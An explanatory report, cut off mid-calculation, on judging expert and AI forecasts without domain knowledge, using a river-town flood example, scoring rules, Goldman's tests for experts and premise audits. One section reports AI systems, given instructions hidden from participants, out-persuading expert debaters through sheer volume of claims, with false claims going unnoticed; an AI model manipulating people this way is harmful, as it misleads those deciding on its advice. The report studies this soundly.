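# How to evaluate experts' and AI systems' forecasts without the domain knowledge they rest on

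## What does it mean for a forecast to depend on assumptions the evaluator lacks?

Forecast evaluation is the practice of judging how far to believe a claim about the future. Meteorologists have argued about how to do this since the nineteenth century, and economists, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts face the same task. But the person judging a forecast often works outside the field. For example, a town council decides whether to pay for a levee, a court hears an epidemiologist, or a minister reads a projection from an economist or from an AI system that writes like one. In this report, an evaluator is a person or body that must judge a forecast without the domain knowledge behind it.

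A forecast combines data about what has happened so far, domain assumptions about how the field works, and an inference, often a calculation, from these to a statement about the future. An outsider can usually read the data and, with some help, follow the inference. The domain assumptions are harder to identify, partly because specialists seldom write down what everyone in their field takes for granted.

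### A flood forecast, worked through

Suppose a river town has a hundred years of records, and in that time the river has reached the houses once, thirty years ago. The town's engineer tells the council that the chance of such a flood is 1% in any year. The data are one flood in a hundred years, and the calculation is a division. Between them stands an assumption: past and future floods come from one unchanging distribution, so that every year on record is an equally good guide to next year. (Real engineers usually fit a curve to each year's highest water instead of counting rare events, which adds an assumption about the shape of the curve.)

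A consultant looks at the same record. She believes that clearing the forest upstream fifty years ago changed how fast rain reaches the river, and that only the years since then resemble the future. Those years had one flood, so she estimates a 2% chance of a flood each year. Both of them have seen the same numbers and done the arithmetic correctly.

The gap matters more over a 30-year mortgage. If we also assume that floods in different years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in that time is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰, where p is the yearly chance.

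| Yearly chance | At least one flood in 30 years | No flood in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (engineer) | 26% | 74% |
| 2% (consultant) | 45% | 55% |

A council might reasonably build the levee at 45% but not at 26%. Suppose it waits to see who is right, and thirty years pass without a flood. The engineer's forecast implied a 74% probability of that result, and the consultant's implied 55%. The ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, is only about 1.4. A councillor who initially found both equally credible should now put about 58% on the engineer. Exactly one flood in those thirty years would have favoured the consultant by a ratio of about 1.5. To reach a ratio of 20 to 1 in the engineer's favour, the town would need nearly 300 years without a flood, which is long enough for the assumption of an unchanging river to fail.

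The United States' emergency management agency, FEMA, uses the 1% figure to draw its flood hazard areas. Its *What Are Flood Maps?* defines them as land with a 1% or greater chance of flooding in any given year, and prefers that wording to the popular "100-year flood". The council can't simply look up whether the assumption behind such figures holds, because specialists dispute it. Hydrologists call the assumption stationarity, which *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) describes as the idea that natural systems fluctuate within an "unchanging envelope of variability". The paper argued that climate change undermines this assumption and that water managers need models whose probabilities shift over time. A published reply, *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, called the announcement premature.

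### Why no method does without assumptions

The philosopher John Norton argued that no method can take the record alone and return the right forecast in every field. His slogan is "All induction is local." Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences with the same logical form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, therefore all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, therefore all samples do. Chemistry texts routinely rely on the first kind of inference after measuring a few samples, but nobody should rely on the second. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. On Norton's account, every inference from observed cases to new ones needs a fact of this kind to justify it, and such facts hold only within particular domains.

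The engineer's inference from the frequency of past floods to the chance of future ones has the same weakness. It is sound unless the river's valley has changed, and an evaluator who knows only the form of the argument cannot tell whether it has.

An evaluator can't make up for missing domain knowledge by preferring simple explanations, because what counts as simple depends on that knowledge. When a straight line and a more complicated curve fit a set of points about equally well, people choose the line. But a relation is a straight line only for a certain choice of variables, Norton points out, and someone studying growth would rightly try an exponential curve first, just as someone studying a cycle would try a sine wave.

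The computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer reached a related conclusion in the 1990s, when they proved the first "no-free-lunch" theorems about machine learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorems with an example in which someone predicts, on each of three mornings, whether their oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules, such as "always tasty" or "the opposite of yesterday". Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is because a rule and a pattern of hits and misses together determine the history, so each of the eight possible patterns occurs in exactly one history. Averaged over all eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half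 the time.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that for any learning algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and some other algorithm does well. This is weaker than Wolpert's conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, which goes too far because it gives every history equal weight, and so assumes that the past has no bearing on the future. The weaker claim needs no such weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer to treat many standard methods as taking two inputs, the data and a model that carries the assumptions. One can then prove that a method works well relative to its model, in the way that counting floods is a good method assuming the years are alike.

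Some researchers disagree. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the no-free-lunch theorems contradict experience. It offers Solomonoff induction, an idealised scheme that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, as proof that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure of any kind. Even if that is right, "some structure" is still an assumption, and it is too weak to settle whether a forest cleared fifty years ago still matters. The philosopher Richard Dawid challenges Norton with a thought experiment in which an inference seems reasonable although no local facts could justify it. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden, 2021) examines this challenge. The evaluator of an ordinary forecast doesn't need to resolve that dispute, because there are plenty of local facts about rivers, epidemics and markets.

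Outcomes don't isolate the faulty assumption either. Suppose the town floods in two of the next ten years. At 1% a year, two or more floods would occur in roughly one decade out of 230, so the council would have good reason to drop the engineer's figure. But it still wouldn't know which assumption was wrong. The distribution could have changed, the years might not be independent, the gauge could be badly placed, or the town may just have had very bad luck. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. He argued that an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong without showing which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge, and it is now called the Duhem-Quine problem.

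The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases from astronomy. Newton's mechanics failed to predict the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics, gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, and so found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, they tried the same repair and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein later explained the orbit. An expert whose forecast has failed can therefore always blame some side assumption, and sometimes the expert will be right.

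### Checking an assumption one could not have supplied

Judging an assumption often takes much less knowledge than producing it. Once the engineer has named stationarity, a councillor who would never have thought of it can ask whether the forest upstream is still there, whether anyone has built a dam, and whether the yearly peaks run higher in the second half of the record than in the first.

Norton gives a general reason to think this works. When the risk of error lies in the form of an inference, we can only judge vaguely how reliable that kind of reasoning tends to be. If we restate the risk as a claim about the domain, such as "this river behaves as it did a century ago", we can look for evidence on the claim and revise it if the evidence goes against it. In a premise audit, the evaluator does this for a whole forecast by listing the assumptions it needs and checking each one separately.

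The reply has limits, because checking one assumption means relying on others. Norton thinks this chain of reasons is ordinary science, and neither infinite nor demonstrably harmful, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it far from clear that he escapes an endless regress. A council can stop sooner than a philosopher, at facts it can verify for itself or on which the specialists agree. A more practical worry is that an honest engineer may be unable to list everything the forecast needs, since on Norton's account a fact can license an inference whether or not the scientist is aware of it. And where the specialists themselves disagree, as they do over stationarity, the audit won't settle the matter. The council can still learn from it that the disputed assumption moves the yearly chance from 1% to 2%, and ask whether the levee is worth its price at both figures.

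### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

The other main way to evaluate a forecast is to look at results instead of examining the assumptions. Norton notes that people often accept a good car mechanic's or physician's diagnosis because the method is reliable, even though they, and sometimes the expert, may not understand it. He adds that this trust is partly a belief about the world, since no method, however expertly followed, finds a system for beating the casino. Testing on outcomes thus replaces many domain assumptions with one, that the method will keep working in the world as it has so far.

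For this, the evaluator needs forecasts they can score against outcomes. A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster is calibrated if these probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not very useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe a "climatological" forecaster who issues the long-run distribution of the weather on every occasion. This forecaster passes the usual calibration check but ignores all information about today's conditions. They therefore want forecasts to be calibrated and, within that constraint, as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on few outcomes.

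The Brier score rewards both qualities. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in 1950, and for a yes-or-no question its modern form is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For two days' forecasts:

- 80% chance of rain, and it rains: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 30% chance of rain, and it stays dry: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average is 0.065, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

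The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters have no incentive to exaggerate. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For example, a forecaster might believe that rain has a 70% chance. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, it would average 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn that different proper rules may still rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

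A score also needs a baseline, a simple forecast that a claimed expert should beat. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scores ten real rain forecasts at 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice today's values. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Nobody could have known the 30% beforehand, but if the historical frequency had been 20%, a forecaster who repeated it would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts beat both baselines, though ten forecasts are a very small sample.

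Forecasts of rare events are hard to evaluate because there are so few events to check them against. Suppose the true yearly chance of a flood in a town is 2%. An engineer who says 1% will have a squared error only 0.0001 higher per year, on average, than a consultant who says 2%, which is too small a difference to detect in one town's records. Over thirty years, a hundred towns would have about 30 floods if the yearly chance were 1% and about 60 if it were 2%. If the towns flooded independently, chance would rarely account for that difference. But one storm can flood a whole valley, so the floods aren't fully independent, and working out how much this weakens the test requires some knowledge of hydrology.

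The test must also use held-out outcomes, which the forecaster did not have when building the method or making the forecast. An engineer who adjusts a model until it reproduces the last century's floods has shown only that the model can be made to fit them. He could instead fit it to the first seventy years and forecast the other thirty, as long as data from those thirty years did not influence his choices about the model. Even then, the test needs some domain knowledge, because theorists have proved that, for a wide class of tests, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass unless the tester limits in advance which probability laws are possible. Auditing premises and testing on held-out outcomes both take time, so an evaluator with only an afternoon will usually start by considering who is making the claim.

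## What can be learned from who is making the claim?

An evaluator who can't judge a forecast on its merits can still look at the person who made it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a "novice" who must choose between two experts who disagree, and who has no time to become an expert first. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror can't check a witness's story against their own memory, but they can find out whether the witness was there and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman, a philosopher, lists five sources of evidence that could do similar work when the witness is an expert:

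- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties ("meta-experts"), including degrees and professional licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The town council could use all five. It could hear the engineer and the consultant argue, ask other hydrologists, look up both people's qualifications, find out whether the consultant's firm hopes to build the levee, and check how their earlier forecasts turned out.

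Interests are often the easiest of these to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't show which reports were wrong, since companies might choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, for example because everyone in it needs the same funding. A novice who asks for a second opinion in such a field will get one with the same bias.

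### What an outsider can assess

Goldman calls a statement "exoteric" if the novice can tell whether it is true, and "esoteric" if the novice can't. For the council, "somebody cleared the forest upstream" is exoteric, while "the clearing changed how fast rain reaches the river" is esoteric.

A statement that only experts can judge now may later become one that anyone can check. Goldman's example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether this is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. Novices can check an expert's track record because statements can change in this way, and Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence when novices can get them.

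An expert's argument usually rests on many premises a novice can't assess, so the novice can rarely accept the conclusion by following the reasoning alone. But Goldman thinks the novice may still learn something indirectly from how the experts argue. Suppose the consultant has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence the engineer offers, and the engineer never has one for hers. The council can't tell whether her rebuttals are correct, but it could reasonably think the best explanation for her performance is that she knows more about the river.

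Goldman calls judging experts by their demeanour a delicate matter. Quick, smooth answers may mean that an expert has thought about the objections before, or that a lawyer has coached the expert. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts. A sign of expertise is useful only to the extent that experts show it more often than non-experts do, and the same test applies to agreement.

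### When a second expert adds nothing

Goldman uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that two experts aren't always better than one.

Suppose the council gives a 50% probability to the claim that the river has changed, and the consultant then says that it has. If she would say so 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the council should raise its probability to 80%.

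Now a hydrologist agrees with her. Write C for the consultant's statement, H for the hydrologist's and R for the claim that the river has changed. The likelihood ratio for the two statements together is

P(C | R) / P(C | not R) × P(H | C and R) / P(H | C and not R).

The left-hand fraction is the consultant's 4. The right-hand fraction is the probability that the hydrologist agrees with her when she is right, divided by the probability that he agrees when she is wrong. If he judges independently and is as reliable as she is, this fraction is also 4. If he repeats whatever she says, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and his agreement adds nothing.

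| What the council hears | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the river has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant alone | 4 | 80% |
| The consultant and a hydrologist who judges independently | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
| The consultant and a hydrologist who always repeats her view | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
| The consultant and a hydrologist who repeats her view half the time and otherwise judges independently | 4 × 0.9/0.6 = 6 | 86% |

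The hydrologist's agreement is worthless as evidence if he agrees with the consultant as often when she is wrong as when she is right. This is true even if he agrees with her only 40% of the time, because the ratio of the two rates is still 1.

Adding more followers doesn't help either. Suppose ten hydrologists repeat the consultant's view, while two others, each as reliable as she is, independently conclude that the river has not changed. Eleven experts now oppose two, but the combined likelihood ratio is 4/16, so the council should put only 20% on the majority's view.

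The council may be wrong to assume that experts are independent just because it has no evidence that they aren't. The philosopher John Pollock suggested a similar assumption to Goldman, who replied that even if two people in a field have never influenced each other, the same third person has often influenced both. With forecasts, the common influence may be a domain assumption. Two engineers who fit a curve to the same flood record, and who both learned to treat rivers as unchanging, will probably agree whether or not this river has changed. Their agreement is good evidence that neither made an arithmetic mistake, but almost no evidence about the assumption.

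The hydrologist's agreement counts only if the council has some reason to think he would have noticed if the consultant had been wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The hydrologist may have reached his view by a separate route, such as his own measurements. Or he may have listened to her reasons, looked for objections she had missed, and found that those objections failed. So it helps to ask a second expert how they came to agree. Degrees and licences need the same care. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the examiners' own methods and beliefs.

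### Can laypeople apply these tests?

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can have good reasons to believe the expert has good reasons. For example, the council can learn that the consultant has been right about six other rivers without understanding hydrology.

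A stronger objection is that laypeople don't know which signs to look for. *In What Way Are You Qualified?* (Martire, 2023) discusses legal scholars who call judges and juries "epistemically incompetent" to tell real experts from impostors and think only other experts can do it. Martire, a psychologist, agrees that experts are the best judges of their own field, but her experiments suggest that laypeople have some competence too.

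She and her colleagues started from eight questions that scholars and scientific bodies consider relevant to the quality of an expert's opinion: whether the field's methods work, whether the expert has training in the field, whether that training covers the specific question, whether the expert's judgements are accurate, whether the opinion is clear about its limits, whether it rests on evidence, whether other experts agree, and whether the expert is honest and objective. They then showed people eligible for jury service an opinion in forensic gait analysis, in which an expert compares how a suspect walks with footage of a crime. Fifty people read about an expert who was strong on all eight points, and on average they rated the opinion's persuasiveness at 88.4 out of 100. In a parallel study, another fifty read about a weak expert and gave an average of 15.4. In a smaller study of Australian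 magistrates, ten gave a strong expert an average of 64.5, and fifteen gave an average of 8.6 to an expert who was weak on four of the points.

These differences are large, but the task was easy because the strong and weak experts differed on many points at once and the researchers told participants what they needed to know. Outside the laboratory, a weak forecaster is unlikely to disclose their weaknesses. Martire herself calls the studies simplistic. In laboratory experiments she ran with Younan in 2021, people regarded both high-quality and low-quality expert evidence positively, and the expert's likeability affected how persuasive they found the evidence.

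Martire finds three gaps in lay judgement. People rarely ask whether the field's methods work at all. When the magistrates could request more information about the gait expert, only about 8% of their requests concerned this. People also prefer experts who give firm conclusions, although real experts tend to be more cautious because they know how complicated the evidence is. And they often fail to notice when an expert leaves their own field. Martire's example is the comedy *My Cousin Vinny*, in which a former mechanic tells a court that she is no expert on tyre marks, proves that she knows a great deal about cars, and then identifies a car from its tyre marks. Audiences find her completely convincing, and a US Deputy Attorney General apparently did too, since he praised her as an expert witness in a speech to forensic scientists.

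The same gaps matter for forecasts. A geologist may have degrees and know in detail how a river behaved over the last thousand years, yet never have shown an ability to predict what it will do next. An evaluator who asks only about the geologist's training won't learn whether the geologist has shown that ability.

### Fluency and persuasion in AI systems

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the novice's problem harder because they write fluently about hydrology, law and medicine alike. A reader can't tell from the style which subjects a system handles well.

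*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers measured the chance that a participant would give a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and participants scored about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. That probability therefore contained information about the model's reliability that readers did not get from its explanations.

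In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. One model's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with the barest responses.

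People paid attention to phrases like "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate. An AI system's expressions of doubt could therefore be useful evidence if its developer has made them track its reliability, but a reader can't tell from the wording whether the developer has done so.

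This study used old models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) and deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. People may overestimate newer models by less, because those models are right more often. The questions were also about existing knowledge, not the future.

More recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiments, people in the UK rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI systems still moved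 opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

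The findings on accuracy are more worrying for an evaluator. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. The effects did fade, and among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a council usually votes on a levee soon after it hears the arguments.

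The people in these conversations were discussing policy and had no particular reason to check what they read, so a careful evaluator of a forecast might do better. Even so, the results weaken Goldman's indirect evidence. Answering every objection at once was a sign of expertise when only a person with deep knowledge could do it. A language model can produce a plausible answer to every objection whether or not its forecast is sound, so the likelihood ratio of such answers is close to 1.

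### Second opinions from other models

A reader can put the same question to several AI systems and see whether they agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

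Some of this may have innocent explanations. A question can have one especially tempting wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. But tempting wrong options are still a problem for the evaluator, because independent training doesn't protect against them if every model tends to choose them.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent and random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 15% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then agree on the right answer 75% of the time and on a wrong one 9% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right only 89% of the time. Agreement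 is still informative, but the chance of error is about five times what an evaluator who assumed independent errors would expect.

Adding more models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them, but an evaluator who doesn't know Colombian law has no way to tell which model that is. (Shared errors aren't the only possible reason for the vote's poor result, because weaker models also had a vote.)

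There is less evidence about forecasts specifically. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors, measured as the probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), had an average correlation of 0.77 with each other. Spiro concludes that consulting all three models is barely better than consulting one.

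The figure overstates how much the models share, because the errors being compared are measured against the same outcome. If two people who know nothing pick numbers at random between 40% and 60%, and half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99, although neither has influenced the other. The evaluator needs to know whether the models agree more than they should once the outcome is taken into account, and a correlation of raw errors doesn't show that. All three models did tend to overestimate the chance that events would happen, and averaging their forecasts can't remove that shared bias.

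AI systems can also serve as meta-experts by grading other systems' answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. Its grades would therefore mislead an evaluator looking for a system better than the judge.

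A language model has no fee or career at stake. This removes a common reason for bias, but also a common reason for care, since a human forecaster who is badly wrong may lose clients. The company that trains the model and the organisation that deploys it still have interests. In the persuasion experiments, researchers instructed the AI systems to change people's minds, and participants did not see those instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that control such systems could decide which positions the systems argue for. If an AI system recommends that the council build a levee, the council should find out who set up the system and what they asked it to do.

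Track records remain the most reliable of Goldman's five sources for judging an AI system, because outcomes don't depend on how fluent the system is or whether other models agree with it. But a record covers only a particular version of a system, used in a particular way. When a developer replaces the model, the new one may be better or worse at the council's kind of question, and the council can't tell which from the old record.

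## How are a forecast's assumptions found and checked?

An evaluator with a few days to spare can look past the forecaster and audit the forecast itself, as outsiders have done with forecasts of climate change and of AI progress. A premise audit has six steps:

1. Restate the forecast as an argument, with the data and premises first and the forecast as the conclusion.
2. Add the unstated premises that the argument needs.
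3. Sort the premises into those the evaluator can check, those that someone in an adjacent field can check, and those that nobody can check yet.
4. Change each premise and see how far the forecast moves.
5. Rank the premises by effect times doubt, meaning the size of that movement multiplied by the probability that the premise is false.
6. For each premise near the top, name an observation that would show it has failed.

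The river town's engineer argues that the river has reached the houses once in a hundred years, so the chance of a flood is 1% a year. To find the missing premises, the council can ask how the 1% could be wrong even if the river has reached the houses only once. Clearing the forest may have changed how the river responds to rain. Someone may have moved the gauge. The storms of the next thirty years may be heavier than those of the last hundred. Suppose also that a power company has just built a small reservoir upstream, and the engineer assumes the operator will lower the water before a storm. The 1% figure depends on that assumption being true and on the first three possibilities being false.

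| Premise of the 1% forecast | Who can check it | Yearly chance if it is false | Doubt | Effect × doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the forest did not change the river | A soil scientist | 2% | 50% | 0.5 points |
| Future storms will be like past ones | Nobody yet | 2% | 40% | 0.4 points |
| The gauge has stayed in one place | The council | 1.5% | 10% | 0.05 points |
| The operator will lower the reservoir before storms | The council | 1% | 50% | 0 points |

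These numbers are invented. In a real audit, the engineer would supply the third column by redoing the calculation with each premise changed, and the doubt would come from whoever had looked into the premise. The council can settle the question of the gauge in an afternoon with the town's records. It can't settle what future storms will be like, so its decision has to allow for both 1% and 2%. (The zero for the reservoir turns out to be misleading, because the table changes only one premise at a time.)

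*Assumption Surfacing*, a guide to a similar exercise, ranks assumptions differently. It first drops any whose opposite would leave the decision unchanged, which is a good way to shorten a list. It then treats those that are both high in impact and highly plausible as the most crucial, whereas multiplying effect by doubt ranks plausible ones lower. The argument may well depend on a plausible, high-impact assumption, but checking it will probably change nothing, so an evaluator with limited time should usually start with the doubtful ones. However, the doubt is itself a guess, and an assumption may seem certain only because nobody in the field has questioned it for years.

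### Methods from intelligence and military planning

US intelligence analysts have a technique called the Key Assumptions Check, which is taught in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. The analysts write down their current conclusion and its premises, keep only those that must be true for the conclusion to stand, and consider what information would undermine each one. *Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the technique, suggests questions to ask about each assumption. One question, which the council needs to ask about its river, is whether the assumption could have been true in the past but be less true now.

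The summary's example is the hunt for the sniper who shot people around Washington, D.C., in 2002. Investigators at first assumed a single white man with military training, driving a white van. A Key Assumptions Check would have rated each part of this description separately, with "male", for example, rated as highly likely. The police eventually arrested a man and a teenager, both Black, in a blue car, and the man was a former soldier. Some parts of the description were therefore right and others wrong, but anyone who treated it as a single assumption had to accept or reject all of it. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, though, and Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) note in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that these techniques have received little systematic evaluation.

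*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. It calls an assumption important if an organisation would have to change its plans significantly were the assumption false. The Army's plan for future warfare assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and the Army had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so. But the plan would stay the same if the Army had to fight alone, so the assumption was not important in this sense. The plan also assumed that American long-range weapons would work well. That assumption was important, because the plan made little sense if they didn't.

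Dewar and colleagues suggest finding unstated assumptions by looking at statements that reflect a choice. An army that writes "We will stress offensive operations" could sensibly have done the opposite, so one can ask what it must believe about the world to have chosen as it did. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is less useful, because no army would plan to produce the worst. The council could read the engineer's report in the same way, passing over "We used the best available data" and looking at "We used the full hundred years." The engineer made that choice because they think the early years still resemble the present.

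They read the Army's documents, interviewed the people who had written them, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. In the sample of the list they published, only the implicit assumptions were arguably important by their own definition. Some assumptions are implicit because nobody has noticed them, and others because people would rather not write them down, such as the assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years.

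Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) calls the important assumptions "load-bearing" and advises planners to concentrate on those that are also vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could overturn them within the period of the plan. For each one, the planners name a signpost, an event or threshold that would show the assumption was failing. The council's signpost for the forest might be that the river peaks several hours sooner after heavy rain than in the old records. The council should write this down before looking at the new measurements, because an engineer who has already seen them can easily explain why they don't matter.

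Dewar says that it is hard to measure directly whether the method prevents surprises, and offers cases instead. In late 2000 he and his colleagues told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep growing. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to think about a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Such cases show that an audit can find a real weakness in a plan. However, they come from the method's developer and don't show how often an audit finds nothing or misses an important assumption.

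### Spot checks

Some forecasts come with too many claims to check them all. An AI system can attach 500 factual statements to a flood forecast within minutes. A council using the forecast could look up a random sample of 20.

Suppose all 20 claims are correct. If a share e of all the claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 20 correct ones would be about (1 − e)²⁰. This chance is 5% when e is about 14%, so the council can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the claims are wrong. When n checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong claims is roughly 3/n. The council would need about 60 checks with no errors to lower the bound to 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

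A bound of 14% is weak when a forecast depends on many claims all being true. If a forecast depended on ten claims, each with an independent 14% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only about 22% of the time.

The bound also applies only to the claims the council was willing to check. Suppose 400 of the 500 are easy to look up, such as rainfall totals and the dates of storms, and the other 100 concern how water moves through soil. Whenever the council draws one of the hard claims, it puts it back and draws an easier one. Its 20 clean checks are then evidence only about the 400 easy claims, and all 100 hard ones could be wrong. Errors are also most likely among the hard claims, since anyone can copy rainfall totals correctly without understanding soil.

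The council would do better to draw its sample from the whole list and count any claim it can't check as wrong until someone has checked it. A sample of 20 would typically include four such claims. Counting them as errors gives an upper bound of about 40% on the error rate, which better reflects how little the council knows. It could then pay a soil scientist to check those four, which would cost far less than a review of the whole forecast.

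### Varying the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's assumptions to see how much the result changes. The simplest way is to change one assumption at a time and leave the others at the forecaster's values, as in the council's table. This is quick and easy to explain, but it doesn't show how the assumptions interact.

If clearing the forest had no effect, rain reaches the reservoir slowly, so it doesn't matter whether the operator has lowered the water. But if the clearing sped up the runoff, a full reservoir will overflow just as the river peaks.

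| Yearly chance of a flood | Operator lowers the reservoir | Operator leaves it full |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing had no effect | 1% | 1% |
| Clearing sped up the runoff | 2% | 4% |

The engineer's forecast of 1% a year is in the top left cell. Changing only the reservoir assumption leaves it at 1%, and changing only the runoff assumption raises it to 2%. Changing both raises it to 4% a year, or a 71% chance of at least one flood in thirty years. A council that only changed one assumption at a time would wrongly conclude that the reservoir is irrelevant and that 2% is the worst case.

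The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol proposed a measure that averages over the other assumptions instead of holding them fixed. Write Y for the forecast and Xᵢ for one of its assumptions. The first-order Sobol index of Xᵢ is

Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Here Var(Y) is the variance of the forecast (its average squared distance from its mean) when all the assumptions vary. E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average forecast for a given value of Xᵢ, with the other assumptions still varying. The index is therefore large if the average forecast changes a lot as Xᵢ varies.

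Suppose the council thinks the four cells of the table equally likely. The calculation then goes as follows:

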